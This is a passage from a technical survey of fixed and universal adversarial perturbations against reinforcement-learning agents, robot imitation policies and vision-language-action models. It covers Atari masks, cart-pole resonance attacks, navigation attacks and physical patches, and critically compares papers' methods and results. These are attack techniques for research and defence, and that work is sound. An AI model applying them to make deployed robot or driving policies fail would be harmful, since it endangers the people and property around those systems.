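Suppose an agent walks a ten-step path and receives 10 points at the end. At each step it can keep left or right. The path is wide for the first nine steps, so either action is safe. The last step runs along a cliff edge, and if the agent keeps right there, it falls and receives nothing.

| Perturbation | Actions it changes | Fooling rate | Return |
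|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 10 |
| A | The nine on the wide path | 90% | 10 |
| B | The one at the cliff edge | 10% | 0 |

An attacker who maximised the fooling rate would choose A, which does no harm. A defender who reduced the fooling rate from 90% to 10% might have replaced A with B.

There is an exact formula for the loss. If V and Q are the value functions of the unperturbed policy, then:

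lost return = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The states sₜ and actions aₜ come from the perturbed episode. The formula holds because Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), so all the V terms cancel except the first. In the cliff example, with γ = 1, V − Q is 0 for a changed action on the wide path and 10 for one at the edge.

The figures from *CIVA* show the same mismatch in practice. On the walking task, the attack that most changed the agent's action probabilities lowered the score by 17%, while the constant perturbation, which changed them less, lowered it by 23%.

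Small changes in action probabilities do limit the harm, but only if they are very small. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that the lost value is at most α·D. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for any allowed false observation. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of actions. The other factor is:

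α = 2 · ( 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ) · (largest possible reward in absolute size)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800. Values in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower a value by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. For a policy that always takes its top-rated action, D is 1 if the attacker can change the action in even one state.

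### The perturbation changes what the policy sees next

A perturbation that changes a policy's action also changes which states the policy reaches, and therefore which inputs the perturbation is later added to. In image classification, the attack doesn't change the distribution that the original images come from.

Korkmaz measured this on six Atari games. In each state of the perturbed episodes, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent would have taken without the perturbation, then compared each action's frequency with its frequency in normal episodes. The frequencies were similar in RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot. They were very different in Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, which suggests that in those games the perturbation had led the agent into states it seldom visits. A fooling rate measured on recordings of normal play may be a poor measure of the perturbation's effect in such games.

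A simple control loop shows why this matters for universal perturbations. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The controller receives the measurement x + δ, where δ is at most 0.1 in size, and steers back by k times that amount:

x′ = x − k(x + δ)

If δ is constant and k is between 0 and 2, the vehicle settles at x = −δ, so its steady error is at most 0.1 for any k in that range.

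The perturbation from i steps before the latest one contributes −k(1 − k)ⁱ·δ to the current position. With k = 0.5, the multipliers are −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. They all have the same sign and add up to −1, so a varying perturbation can't cause a larger error than the 0.1 that a constant δ causes.

With k = 1.5, the controller overshoots, and the multipliers are −1.5, +0.75, −0.375 and so on. They still add up to −1, so a constant δ again gives a steady error of 0.1. But an attacker who alternates the sign of δ makes every contribution point the same way. The sizes of the multipliers add up to 3, so the error reaches 0.3:

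| Step | x with δ always +0.1 | x with δ alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.150 | −0.150 |
| 2 | −0.075 | +0.225 |
| 3 | −0.113 | −0.263 |
| 4 | −0.094 | +0.281 |
| Long run | −0.1 | ±0.3 |

With k = 1.9, the alternating attack gives an error of 1.9, which is 19 times the error from a constant perturbation. How much an attacker loses by keeping the perturbation constant therefore depends on the whole loop, not only on the network. Limiting the perturbation's rate of change gives an error between these two cases. With k = 1.5 and a limit of ε̄, the largest lasting error is 0.1 + ε̄ for any ε̄ up to 0.2, so Liang and colleagues' usual choice of ε/5 would give 0.12.

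### Persistent perturbations and resonance

Control engineers call the sum of the absolute multipliers the system's ℒ1 norm. It is the largest factor by which a loop can amplify a bounded perturbation that never stops. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) applies this idea to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker adds a small error to the measured angle of the pole at every step.

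Their attack works like the alternating one. It approximates the loop as linear, computes how much an error at each past step would affect the final angle, and chooses each error's sign so that the effects add up. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole's angle deviated by 0.44 degrees. In a million steps with random errors of the same size, the deviation never exceeded 0.073 degrees.

Wang and colleagues explain that the attack can "excite the resonance" of the loop, much as small, well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. Random errors almost never have the right timing, so even very long random tests can miss this weakness. The experiment compared the attack only with random errors, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker would lose by keeping the error constant. Russo and Proutiere note that an attacker's main goal can also be to cause oscillations, for example to make the agent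 waste energy.

Wang and colleagues can also certify that the pole stays within a safe range:

1. Guess a range for the measurements.
2. Use a verifier for neural networks to bound the control actions that the network can output within that range.
3. Use sums of absolute multipliers to bound the measurements that those actions and the attacker's errors could produce.
4. If these measurements stay inside the guessed range, the system can never leave it. If they don't, enlarge the range and try again.

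For one safety limit, this method certified errors 5.3 times larger than those certified by a standard method that describes the network only by its largest amplification. The certificate also covers constant errors, but in loops that overshoot it probably understates how large they can safely be, just as a per-input certificate does for universal perturbations.

Both the lane example and the cart-pole experiment assume that the attacker changes the measurement itself. A policy with a camera must estimate x from pixels, and a fixed pattern in the image might raise that estimate in some views and lower it in others. Suppose a sticker raised the estimate by 0.1 when the vehicle was on one side of the lane and lowered it by 0.1 when the vehicle was on the other. With k = 1.5, the vehicle would swing between +0.3 and −0.3, so this fixed sticker would do as much damage as the best varying attack.

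## Fixed perturbations against reinforcement-learning agents

Most experiments with fixed perturbations against policies use Atari games. Some researchers tried to lower an agent's score, while others tried to control its behaviour. Controlling behaviour requires more than one perturbation.

### One mask for each action

*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) describes an attack meant to make an agent follow a policy chosen by the attacker. The attack uses one fixed pattern, or mask, for each action in the game. At each step, the attacker's policy picks an action, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the frame the agent is about to receive. Each mask is universal because it has to produce its action on any frame, but the mask can change from step to step.

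To compute the masks, the attacker needs the agent's parameters and 10,000 observations of its normal play. For each action a, gradient ascent looks for the mask δₐ that maximises:

E[ log π(a | oₜ + δₐ, earlier frames) ] − α‖δₐ‖₂, subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε

The penalty weight α makes the masks fainter. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but describes its effect as reducing the mask's norm.)

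The attacker alters only the newest of the four frames in the agent's state. In the formula, the three older frames are clean. The masks worked even though, during an attack, those frames still contain the masks from the three previous steps, which may have been for other actions.

Hussenot and colleagues trained the victims with DQN and the target policy with Rainbow, a later algorithm, and chose games where Rainbow scores clearly higher. Almost any disruption lowers an agent's score, so a low score would be poor evidence of control. A DQN agent that starts to score like Rainbow is much more likely to be copying it. A high share of matching actions isn't enough to show control either. In one test, the masks produced the target action 85% of the time, but the agent's score never reached Rainbow's. At that rate the agent misses the target action about once every seven steps, compared with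 once every hundred at 99%.

The results were similar in all three games, Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. The best masks made the agents take the target action more than 99% of the time and raised their return to Rainbow's level. This required an ε of at least 0.04 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 10 on a 0 to 255 scale. Each result is an average over five DQN agents with 80 episodes each.

For comparison, Hussenot and colleagues computed a new FGSM perturbation of the newest frame at every step. These perturbations produced at most about 75% of the target actions in Space Invaders and did not match Rainbow's return in any game. FGSM takes only one gradient step, while each mask comes from a long search, so we can't conclude from this comparison that fixed masks are generally stronger than per-input perturbations.

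Black-box control seems harder. On Air Raid, Hussenot and colleagues computed 100 candidate masks per action on four substitute DQN agents, then queried the victim to find which worked best. The attack succeeded, but less often than when the attacker had the victim's parameters, and they call the result preliminary.

### One perturbation for every state

Tekgul and Marchal tested how much a single fixed perturbation can lower an agent's return. Their attacker records one episode, copies the agent's network, and keeps only the critical states, where the choice of action seems to matter most. For each state, the attacker turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and computes their variance across actions. A state is critical if this variance is at least the average for the episode.

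If two actions both have a Q-value of 1, each has probability 0.5 and the variance is 0. If their Q-values are 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the variance is 0.20. In the cliff-edge example, this rule would discard the nine harmless steps and keep the dangerous one. However, the rule depends on the network's own estimates, and the search that follows doesn't check how bad the new action is.

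The attacker then runs the original 2016 DeepFool-based algorithm until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the critical states or the search reaches its limit. UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames. For UAP-O, which uses the same pattern for all four, the attacker also averages each DeepFool step over the frames.

OSFW(U) is much simpler. It averages the loss gradients over k states from the recorded episode, without selecting the critical ones, and takes a single step:

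δ = ε · sign( (1/k) · Σ ∇ₛ L(θ, sᵢ, aᵢ) )

Here aᵢ is the action that the agent prefers in state sᵢ.

Tekgul and Marchal attacked nine agents, one for each combination of three games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway) and three learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), and averaged each result over ten episodes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale, every attack destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. Random noise had little effect. These are the returns of the DQN agents:

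| Attack, ε = 0.01 | When the attacker computes the perturbation | Return on Pong | Return on Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM | At every step | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW | Once per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| UAP-S | Once, in advance | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | Once, in advance | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| OSFW(U) | Once, in advance | −21.0 | 0.5 |

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so the fixed perturbations turned a perfect player into one that loses almost every point.

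The attacks differed more at smaller budgets. FGSM was the strongest overall. UAP-S was usually second, and it cut the return by more than half in all nine cases once ε reached 0.004, about one step of an 8-bit image. UAP-O needed an ε of about 0.006 to be effective. Using the same pattern in every frame therefore weakens the attack only slightly, so these networks must respond strongly to the content of individual frames, not just to differences between them.

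The main advantage of a universal perturbation here is that the attacker doesn't need to rewrite the older frames in the agent's memory, which FGSM requires in these tests. Speed matters less, because both attacks fit in the roughly 16 milliseconds between frames. Adding a stored perturbation takes 0.027 milliseconds, and FGSM takes 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds on Pong. OSFW's computation during each Pong episode takes 5 to 7 seconds, long enough for the agent to make about a hundred decisions. Computing UAP-S in advance takes 11 to 42 seconds on average, and UAP-O takes 56 to 138 seconds.

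The attacks were weaker on Walker2d and Humanoid, two simulated robots whose PPO policies output continuous joint commands. Tekgul and Marchal report that the attacks were effective only when ε was at least 0.2. FGSM did the most damage on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the fixed perturbation did more damage than FGSM once ε reached 0.12.

Tekgul and Marchal attribute this to the attacker optimising the wrong quantity. These agents have no Q-values for individual actions, so the attacker looked for a perturbation that lowered the estimate of the critic, a network that estimates the value of a state. But a separate network chooses the actions, and it may still choose well when the critic's estimate is low. They suggest attacking the action network directly but didn't test this. The policies also receive body measurements such as joint angles instead of thousands of pixels, which gives the attacker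 fewer inputs to change and makes the budgets hard to compare with those for Atari.

### Are Atari frames too similar?

Successive Atari frames are nearly identical, and one episode often looks much like the next. A perturbation that works on one frame might work on others only because the frames are so similar. If so, these results would overstate the danger to agents in more varied environments.

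Tekgul and Marchal checked this by running OSFW(U) on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, which have little in common. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, OSFW(U)'s fooling rate was at most 30%, compared with 78% for the DeepFool-based algorithm. They took the 78% from the original 2016 paper, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap is large.

This result supports part of the objection. OSFW(U) takes one step along an average gradient, which works when the gradients point in similar directions but not when they cancel out. It ruined the performance of almost every Atari agent but did poorly on ImageNet, so Atari does seem to be an easy case for universal attacks, and success there is weak evidence that an attack would work elsewhere.

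A better search can find universal perturbations for varied images too. Hussenot and colleagues used the CopyCAT procedure to compute a perturbation from 80 ImageNet photographs, and it made VGG-16 label 88% of 920 other photographs as "tiger shark". Tekgul and Marchal conclude that UAP-S would mislead policies more than OSFW(U) in complex environments. That is plausible, but both ImageNet tests used classifiers, and testing the claim properly requires a policy that sees varied scenes.

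### Navigation through scanned buildings

*Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2023) tested such policies in Habitat, a simulator in which an agent moves through 3D models of buildings. The agent has up to 500 actions to reach a given point, using either a colour camera or a depth sensor.

They also changed what the attacker optimises. The standard universal perturbation minimises the average probability of the agent's preferred action over states from normal play. Because changed actions are a poor measure of harm, Ying and colleagues minimise the return J(δ) directly. A policy under a constant δ is just another policy, π(a | s + δ), so the usual policy gradient theorem gives:

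∇J(δ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q_δ(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s + δ) ]

The states and actions in this average come from episodes with δ applied, and Q_δ is the expected return when δ continues to be applied. The gradient therefore favours changes to the actions that most affect the return. The attacker needs to differentiate only through the policy, not through the simulator.

The first method, Reward UAP, repeatedly runs a few episodes with the current perturbation, estimates Q_δ from the rewards that followed each action (or uses the agent's own Q-function), and moves δ against the gradient. Trajectory UAP requires only a record of whether the agent reached its goal in each episode. Each action in a successful episode gets a weight of γ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of steps left, and actions in failed episodes get a weight of zero. This makes the estimates less noisy, but episodes in which the attack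 has already succeeded give the search no information.

The table shows how often the agent reached its goal when the attacker computed the perturbation from only five episodes. Gibson and Matterport3D are collections of scanned real buildings, with 994 and 495 test episodes respectively. The Habitat test set has 100 episodes.

| Sensor and test set | No attack | Standard universal perturbation | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
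|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, Habitat test set | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Camera, Gibson | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Camera, Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Depth, Habitat test set | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Depth, Gibson | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Fixed perturbations don't need Atari's repetitive screens to work. Optimising the return helps less consistently. It helped a lot against the depth agent on Gibson, but in most other cases the standard perturbation already left little room for improvement. On the Habitat test set, increasing the number of episodes from 5 to 15 lowered the depth agent's success rate to 16% with Reward UAP, while the rate with the standard perturbation stayed at 49%. Reward UAP seems to need enough episodes to estimate the gradient well.

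Ying and colleagues limit the perturbation's root-mean-square size to 0.5 for the camera and 0.03 for the depth sensor, but don't give the pixel scale. A change of 0.5 would overwhelm the image on a 0 to 1 scale and be almost invisible on a 0 to 255 scale. They also don't report a test with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the perturbation being adversarial. Both omissions matter most for the camera results.

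### Directions shared between states and games

Korkmaz compared perturbations computed from one random state of an Atari game with random noise of the same ℓ2 norm. The table shows the impact of each, measured as the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop.

| Game under attack | Impact, perturbation from the same game | Impact, perturbation from another game | Impact, random noise |
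|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

These figures are for a search that favours changing few pixels. When the search instead minimised the ℓ2 change, perturbations from another game had an impact of 0.04 or less in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, no more than noise. So only some sensitive directions carry over between games.

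A linear policy shows how one direction can affect many states. Suppose the policy gives action a the score wₐ·s and takes the action with the highest score. Adding c·w_b to every state, with c > 0, raises the score of action b by c‖w_b‖² and raises the other scores by less if the weight vectors are not too similar. If c is large enough, the policy chooses b in almost every state, and the return falls sharply if b is a bad action in many of them. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared directions as evidence that deep policies also learn an approximately linear structure.

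The actions are consistent with this in some games. The most common replacement accounted for 71% of the changed actions in CrazyClimber and 35% in JamesBond, but only 19% in TimePilot.

Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different games learn the same fragile features, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the perturbations do harm. In CrazyClimber, the perturbation kept pushing the agent towards one action, which left it stuck in a state it could probably have escaped with almost any other action. A perturbation from another game could do the same without representing any feature the two games share. Forcing an unperturbed agent to take that action just as often would show how much of the damage comes from repetition alone.

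Perturbations may also be universal because a policy is sensitive to particular places on the screen. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) set each pixel to zero in turn, recorded how much worse the resulting action was according to the agent's Q-values, and added up the losses over many states. In RoadRunner, the most sensitive pixels formed a few rows in an area that the agent can't enter. In BankHeist, they included part of the fuel gauge. A fixed perturbation can exploit such places because they don't move. After adversarial training, the sensitive pixels in RoadRunner were in a different part of the screen.

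### Constant and changing perturbations against a world model

The agents in these Atari experiments have little or no memory beyond the last few frames. DreamerV3 has a running memory, which it updates with a learned model of its environment. In *CIVA*, Wang and colleagues argue that this memory weakens perturbations that change erratically from frame to frame. Their attack changes the perturbation smoothly, using a small set of fixed patterns.

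For each of 600 frames, the method first computes a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate of the agent's future return. A singular value decomposition of these perturbations then gives 32 patterns, which account for more than 95% of the perturbations' total squared size, although each frame has 12,288 pixel values. At each step of the attack, a short search chooses how to combine the 32 patterns, and a moving average smooths the result over time.

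Wang and colleagues compared this with a constant perturbation on three tasks, using an ℓ∞ budget of 24 on the 0 to 255 scale. Crafter is a survival game that rewards the agent for reaching new achievements.

| Task | Return without attack | Return, constant perturbation | Return, CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 952 | 731 | 704 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Letting the perturbation change helped the attack greatly on Pong, slightly on the walking task and not at all on Crafter. On the walking task, the choice of patterns mattered more. The 32 patterns reduced return by 26%, 32 random patterns by 7%, and a search over all the pixels at every step by only 13%. The directions that lower the critic's estimate therefore seem to be shared across frames, much as the boundary normals of image classifiers are shared across images.

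The Pong result differs sharply from Tekgul and Marchal's. Their constant perturbations made Pong agents lose almost every point at a budget of 0.01, while Wang and colleagues' lowered DreamerV3's score by three points at 0.094, more than nine times that budget. DreamerV3's memory may make it more robust, but the perturbation may also have been a poor one, because Wang and colleagues fitted it to change the agent's action probabilities, not to lower its return. A constant perturbation from Ying and colleagues' method would be a fairer comparison.

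The size of the gap on Pong is also uncertain. Each figure is supposed to be an average over five episodes, yet the scores for all six attacks are whole numbers, which is unlikely unless they were rounded. The attacks begin only after 200 steps of each 1,000-step episode. On the walking task, the agent had probably earned about a fifth of its return by then, so even a perfect attack could not have reduced the return to zero.

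### Universal masks as fingerprints

A universal perturbation can also help an agent's owner recognise a stolen copy. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) looks for masks that fool the owner's policy in most states but don't transfer to independently trained policies. A suspect policy that makes the same mistakes as the owner's under these masks is probably a copy.

To find a mask, the method averages gradients over randomly chosen states, as OSFW(U) does, but uses a different loss. This loss favours masks that change the actions of the owner's policy and penalises changes to the actions of five independent policies, in states where the owner's policy and the independent policy would normally agree. The method keeps only masks with a high enough fooling rate and low enough transfer to the independent policies. To test a suspect policy, it uses ten masks, adding each to the suspect's observations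 for 40 steps of a separate episode, and compares the suspect's actions with those of the owner's policy on the same perturbed states. A mask counts as a vote for "stolen" if at least half of the actions match, and the majority vote decides.

Tekgul and Asokan trained six agents on Pong and MsPacman. The test identified exact copies of all six and flagged none of the 30 independent policies as copies. The masks mostly exploit weaknesses of one trained network, unlike the perturbations that Korkmaz found to work across games and algorithms. Whether a universal perturbation transfers therefore depends partly on what the attacker searches for.

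A thief might retrain the copy to hide its origin. After 200 more episodes of training, the Pong copies still matched the owner's actions 88% to 94% of the time under the masks. On MsPacman, the test missed two of the three retrained copies, but those two had lost more than half of the possible score.

Perturbations based on DeepFool made poor fingerprints because they move each state just across the nearest decision boundary, and a little retraining can shift that boundary. In Pong states where the original and retrained DQN agents chose the same action without a mask, their actions matched only 12% of the time under these perturbations, compared with 92% under Tekgul and Asokan's masks. Adversarial training of the stolen agent defeated the masks on Pong, lowering the match to 4% without reducing the agent's score. This no longer worked on Pong when the owner had already adversarially trained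 the policy and made new masks for it.

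## Fixed perturbations and patches against robot and driving policies

Many robot policies learn by copying people, whereas game-playing agents learn from rewards. The recorded demonstrations help an attacker because they contain the correct actions, which a game doesn't provide. Physical attacks are also practical against robots, since a pattern on a table can stay in view of the robot's cameras for a whole task.

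### How robots learn from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning applied to control. People demonstrate a task, and a network π learns to predict their action a from the observation s. The simplest version minimises the squared error E[ ‖π(s) − a‖² ]. If some people steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, this loss is lowest for the average action, which steers straight into the obstacle.

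A diffusion policy can represent both routes. It starts with a random sequence of future actions, and a network removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the camera images. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again. During training, a program adds known noise n to the demonstrated actions, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising E[ ‖n − n_θ(s, aₖ, k)‖² ], where aₖ is the noisy action sequence at noise level k.

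A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction such as "pick up the cup". A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a language model combines them with the instruction, and a final stage outputs a command for the arm, often seven numbers for movement, rotation and grip. OpenVLA, a widely used public model, outputs its actions one token at a time, the way a language model writes text. π0 instead generates continuous movements by a method related to diffusion. World action models, a newer, related type, also learn to predict how the scene will change.

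### A fixed perturbation against diffusion policies

In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked publicly released diffusion policies on six simulated tasks. The attacker has the policy's parameters and training demonstrations. One version of the attack computes a new perturbation at every decision, and the other computes a fixed one in advance. The fixed version has a separate pattern for each camera and each position in the observation history, like the UAP-S attack on Atari agents.

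Both versions raise the noise-prediction loss instead of the error in the final actions. Differentiating through the whole denoising chain took about 70 seconds per attack, compared with less than 2 seconds for the noise-prediction loss.

The table shows how often each policy completed its task in 50 attempts, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale. "Transformer" and "CNN" are two designs for the denoising network.

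| Task and network | No attack | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | New perturbation at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, transformer | 100% | 100% | 80% | 62% |
| Lift, CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can, transformer | 92% | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Can, CNN | 98% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Square, transformer | 92% | 82% | 4% | 0% |
| Square, CNN | 94% | 94% | 62% | 38% |
| Toolhang, transformer | 86% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
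| Toolhang, CNN | 80% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Random noise did little harm, so the damage depends on the pattern. The fixed perturbation was often almost as harmful as one that changed at each decision. But when the attacker tried to push the Lift transformer towards one chosen action, the fixed perturbation left success at 94%, while the changing one lowered it to 2%.

Chen and colleagues think the weak point is the image encoder. Their perturbation moved the encoder's output much further than random noise did in a policy that the attack defeated, but not in one that resisted it. They compared only one policy of each kind, and the two performed different tasks.

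### Five imitation-learning algorithms

A broader comparison comes from Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* They describe earlier attacks on behaviour cloning as limited to perturbations computed online, which overlooks Chen and colleagues' fixed one, but they were the first to compare several algorithms and to test transfer between them. The five algorithms are:

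- Vanilla behaviour cloning, which predicts one action directly.
- LSTM-GMM, which adds a memory and gives probabilities to several possible actions.
- Implicit behaviour cloning, which learns a score for every pair of observation and action, then searches for the action with the best score.
- Diffusion policy.
- VQ-BeT, a transformer that chooses short movements from a learned list.

A simulated arm performs three tasks: lifting a small cube (Lift), moving a drink can into a bin (Can), and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The attacker adds one fixed perturbation to the images from the front and wrist cameras but does not change the arm's position measurements. The attacker chooses the perturbation to maximise the policy's average training loss over the demonstrations, so the attack targets the universal risk, with the demonstrated action as the label.

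The search needs no simulator and no information about whether the task succeeded. The budget is 0.0625 on a 0 to 1 scale, about twice what Chen and colleagues used. Each cell below gives the success rate over 150 attempts, first without an attack and then under a direct white-box attack.

| Algorithm | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
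| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Kalra and colleagues report that direct attacks lower success by at least 65%. This holds for the average over the five algorithms on each task, but not for every algorithm, since implicit behaviour cloning lost only 7 points on Lift. They conclude that implicit methods, which they take to include diffusion policies, are more robust than methods that predict actions directly. The evidence for this is thin. Implicit behaviour cloning hardly ever completes Can or Square even without an attack, so its robustness can be judged only on Lift. On that task, the diffusion policy did about as well as VQ-BeT, which predicts actions directly.

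They also tested attacks made without access to the victim's parameters. For the next table, the attacker computed the perturbation on one diffusion policy, and the diffusion policy in the fourth row is a separately trained copy of it. Each cell gives success under random noise of the same budget, then under the transferred perturbation.

| Policy under attack | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
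| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 100% → 93% | 72% → 1% | 64% → 4% |
| LSTM-GMM | 41% → 16% | 83% → 11% | 41% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 77% | 2% → 2% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 97% | 99% → 0% | 96% → 12% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 100% | 93% → 50% | 68% → 22% |

Perturbations transfer well between algorithms on Can and Square, perhaps because all five algorithms use the same type of image encoder. However, they transfer much better from the diffusion policy than to it. Perturbations computed on the other four algorithms left the diffusion policy with 87% to 93% success on Square.

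One of Kalra and colleagues' headline results is that transfer attacks lower success on Lift by up to 88%. That figure is for LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. Random noise alone, used as a control, lowered it to 41%, which makes the attack's effect look smaller.

### Why the task's tolerance matters

The same kind of transferred perturbation left one diffusion policy with 97% success on Lift and another with 12% on Square. Kalra and colleagues attribute the difference to Lift's larger margin of error. Lift only requires the arm to grip a cube somehow and raise it, whereas Square requires it to line up a nut with a rod.

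A success rate measures a perturbation's effect relative to the error the task tolerates. If a perturbation always shifts the gripper by 6 millimetres, the policy would succeed every time at a task that tolerates errors of 20 millimetres and fail every time at one that tolerates 2 millimetres. A policy that looks robust on an easy task may therefore have been pushed just as far off course as one that fails a hard task.

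Precision can't be the whole explanation, because random noise of the same size left the diffusion policy at 96% on Square. The effects of random noise probably cancel out.

The networks also differ between tasks, because each task has its own demonstrations and policy. On Lift, the direct attack lowered the diffusion policy to 47%, so harmful perturbations exist within the budget, but the transferred one was not among them. Measuring the shift in the gripper's position on both tasks would show how much of the contrast comes from tolerance and how much from poor transfer.

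### Patches and objects against vision-language-action models

Since late 2025, most work on fixed attacks against VLAs has used patches or textured objects instead of faint perturbations of the whole image. The main studies differ in what the attacker knows and what a single pattern must generalize across.

At a minimum, a patch must keep working until the end of an episode. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the opening frames of an episode and access to some of the model's internal signals, such as its attention to parts of the image. The patch then stayed fixed for the rest of the episode. They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Depending on the group, the OpenVLA model failed in 73% to 91% of episodes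 when the attacker had 30 opening frames, and in 33% to 83% when it had 10.

Those rates count every failed episode, including ones that would have failed anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA fails 46% of the Long tasks with no patch. But one of the weaker attacks in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a failure rate of only 12% on Long, so the two groups' set-ups may differ.

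Making an attack work across viewpoints is harder, because some of the cameras move with the arm. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a textured sphere with a 3-centimetre radius, placed at random in the workspace. The attacker sees only the model's outputs. One texture had to work on 13 simulated two-arm tasks and on two models, π0 and RDT. On a tidy table, average success fell from 75% to 36% for π0 and from 57% to 26% for RDT. With clutter and changing light, both models fell from about 35% to 2%. The drop was about half as large when only one of the three cameras could see the sphere. The search for the texture used the same tasks and models as the test, so these results don't show that it transfers to new ones.

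*When Robots Obey the Patch* tests whether a patch made using the gradients of one OpenVLA model also works against other models. The patch covers 5% of the image. It cut task success from 98% to 6% on a version of OpenVLA with different fine-tuning, but only from 92% to 86% on π0, which has a different design and training data.

The paper justifies the transfer with a bound. Suppose the victim's image features are roughly a linear function of the first model's, g(x) = z(x)·A + e(x), and the patch changes the remainder e by at most ε_E. If the patch moves the first model's features by Δz, it moves the victim's by at least:

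σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε_E

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A. The evidence offered is that a linear map explains about 65% of the variance in the victim's features and that the strongest correlations are close to 1. Both results are compatible with a σ_min near zero, which would make the bound uninformative. The bound also covers only the change in features, which may not make the robot fail.

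π0 isn't immune to transferred patches. Liu and colleagues recomputed the patch method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* on FastWAM, a world action model, and placed the result under an object that the robot had to handle. This lowered π0's success from 93% to 49%. Their own patch lowered it to 26%. The original test had deliberately kept the patch away from the objects, so its weak result on π0 may owe as much to the patch's position as to the model.

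The patch's position mattered a great deal in Liu and colleagues' tests. FastWAM's success rate was 33% with the patch under the object but 73% to 86% with the same patch elsewhere on the table. In six two-object tasks, they moved the same patch under the second object, and the robots completed 7 of 300 attempts across five policies. In 90% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so the patch hadn't simply disabled the robot.

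Attackers can also design patches to steer a VLA towards a chosen action, as Han and colleagues did with patches that look like ordinary pictures. OpenVLA failed on every LIBERO task when the attacker had its parameters, and in 86% of attempts when the attacker could see only its predicted actions. The main measure in simulation appears to be ordinary task failure, since the rate is 23.5% even without a patch. These rates are therefore weak evidence that the patches control the robot, which can fail without taking the action the attacker chose.

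| Study | What the attacker has | What one pattern had to work across | Success in simulation, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | Parameters of a different model | Time, tasks, models | 98% → 6% (related model), 92% → 86% (π0) |
| Wang and colleagues | Some internal signals and an episode's first frames | Time within one episode | 19% with the attack (OpenVLA, 30 frames) |
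| Yang and colleagues | The victim's outputs | Time, viewpoints, 13 tasks, two models | 75% → 36% (π0), 57% → 26% (RDT) |
| Han and colleagues | The victim's outputs | Time, scenes, instructions | 77% → 14% (OpenVLA) |
| Liu and colleagues | Parameters of a different model | Time, viewpoints, tasks, models | 93–99% → 26–50% (four models) |

### Tests on physical robots

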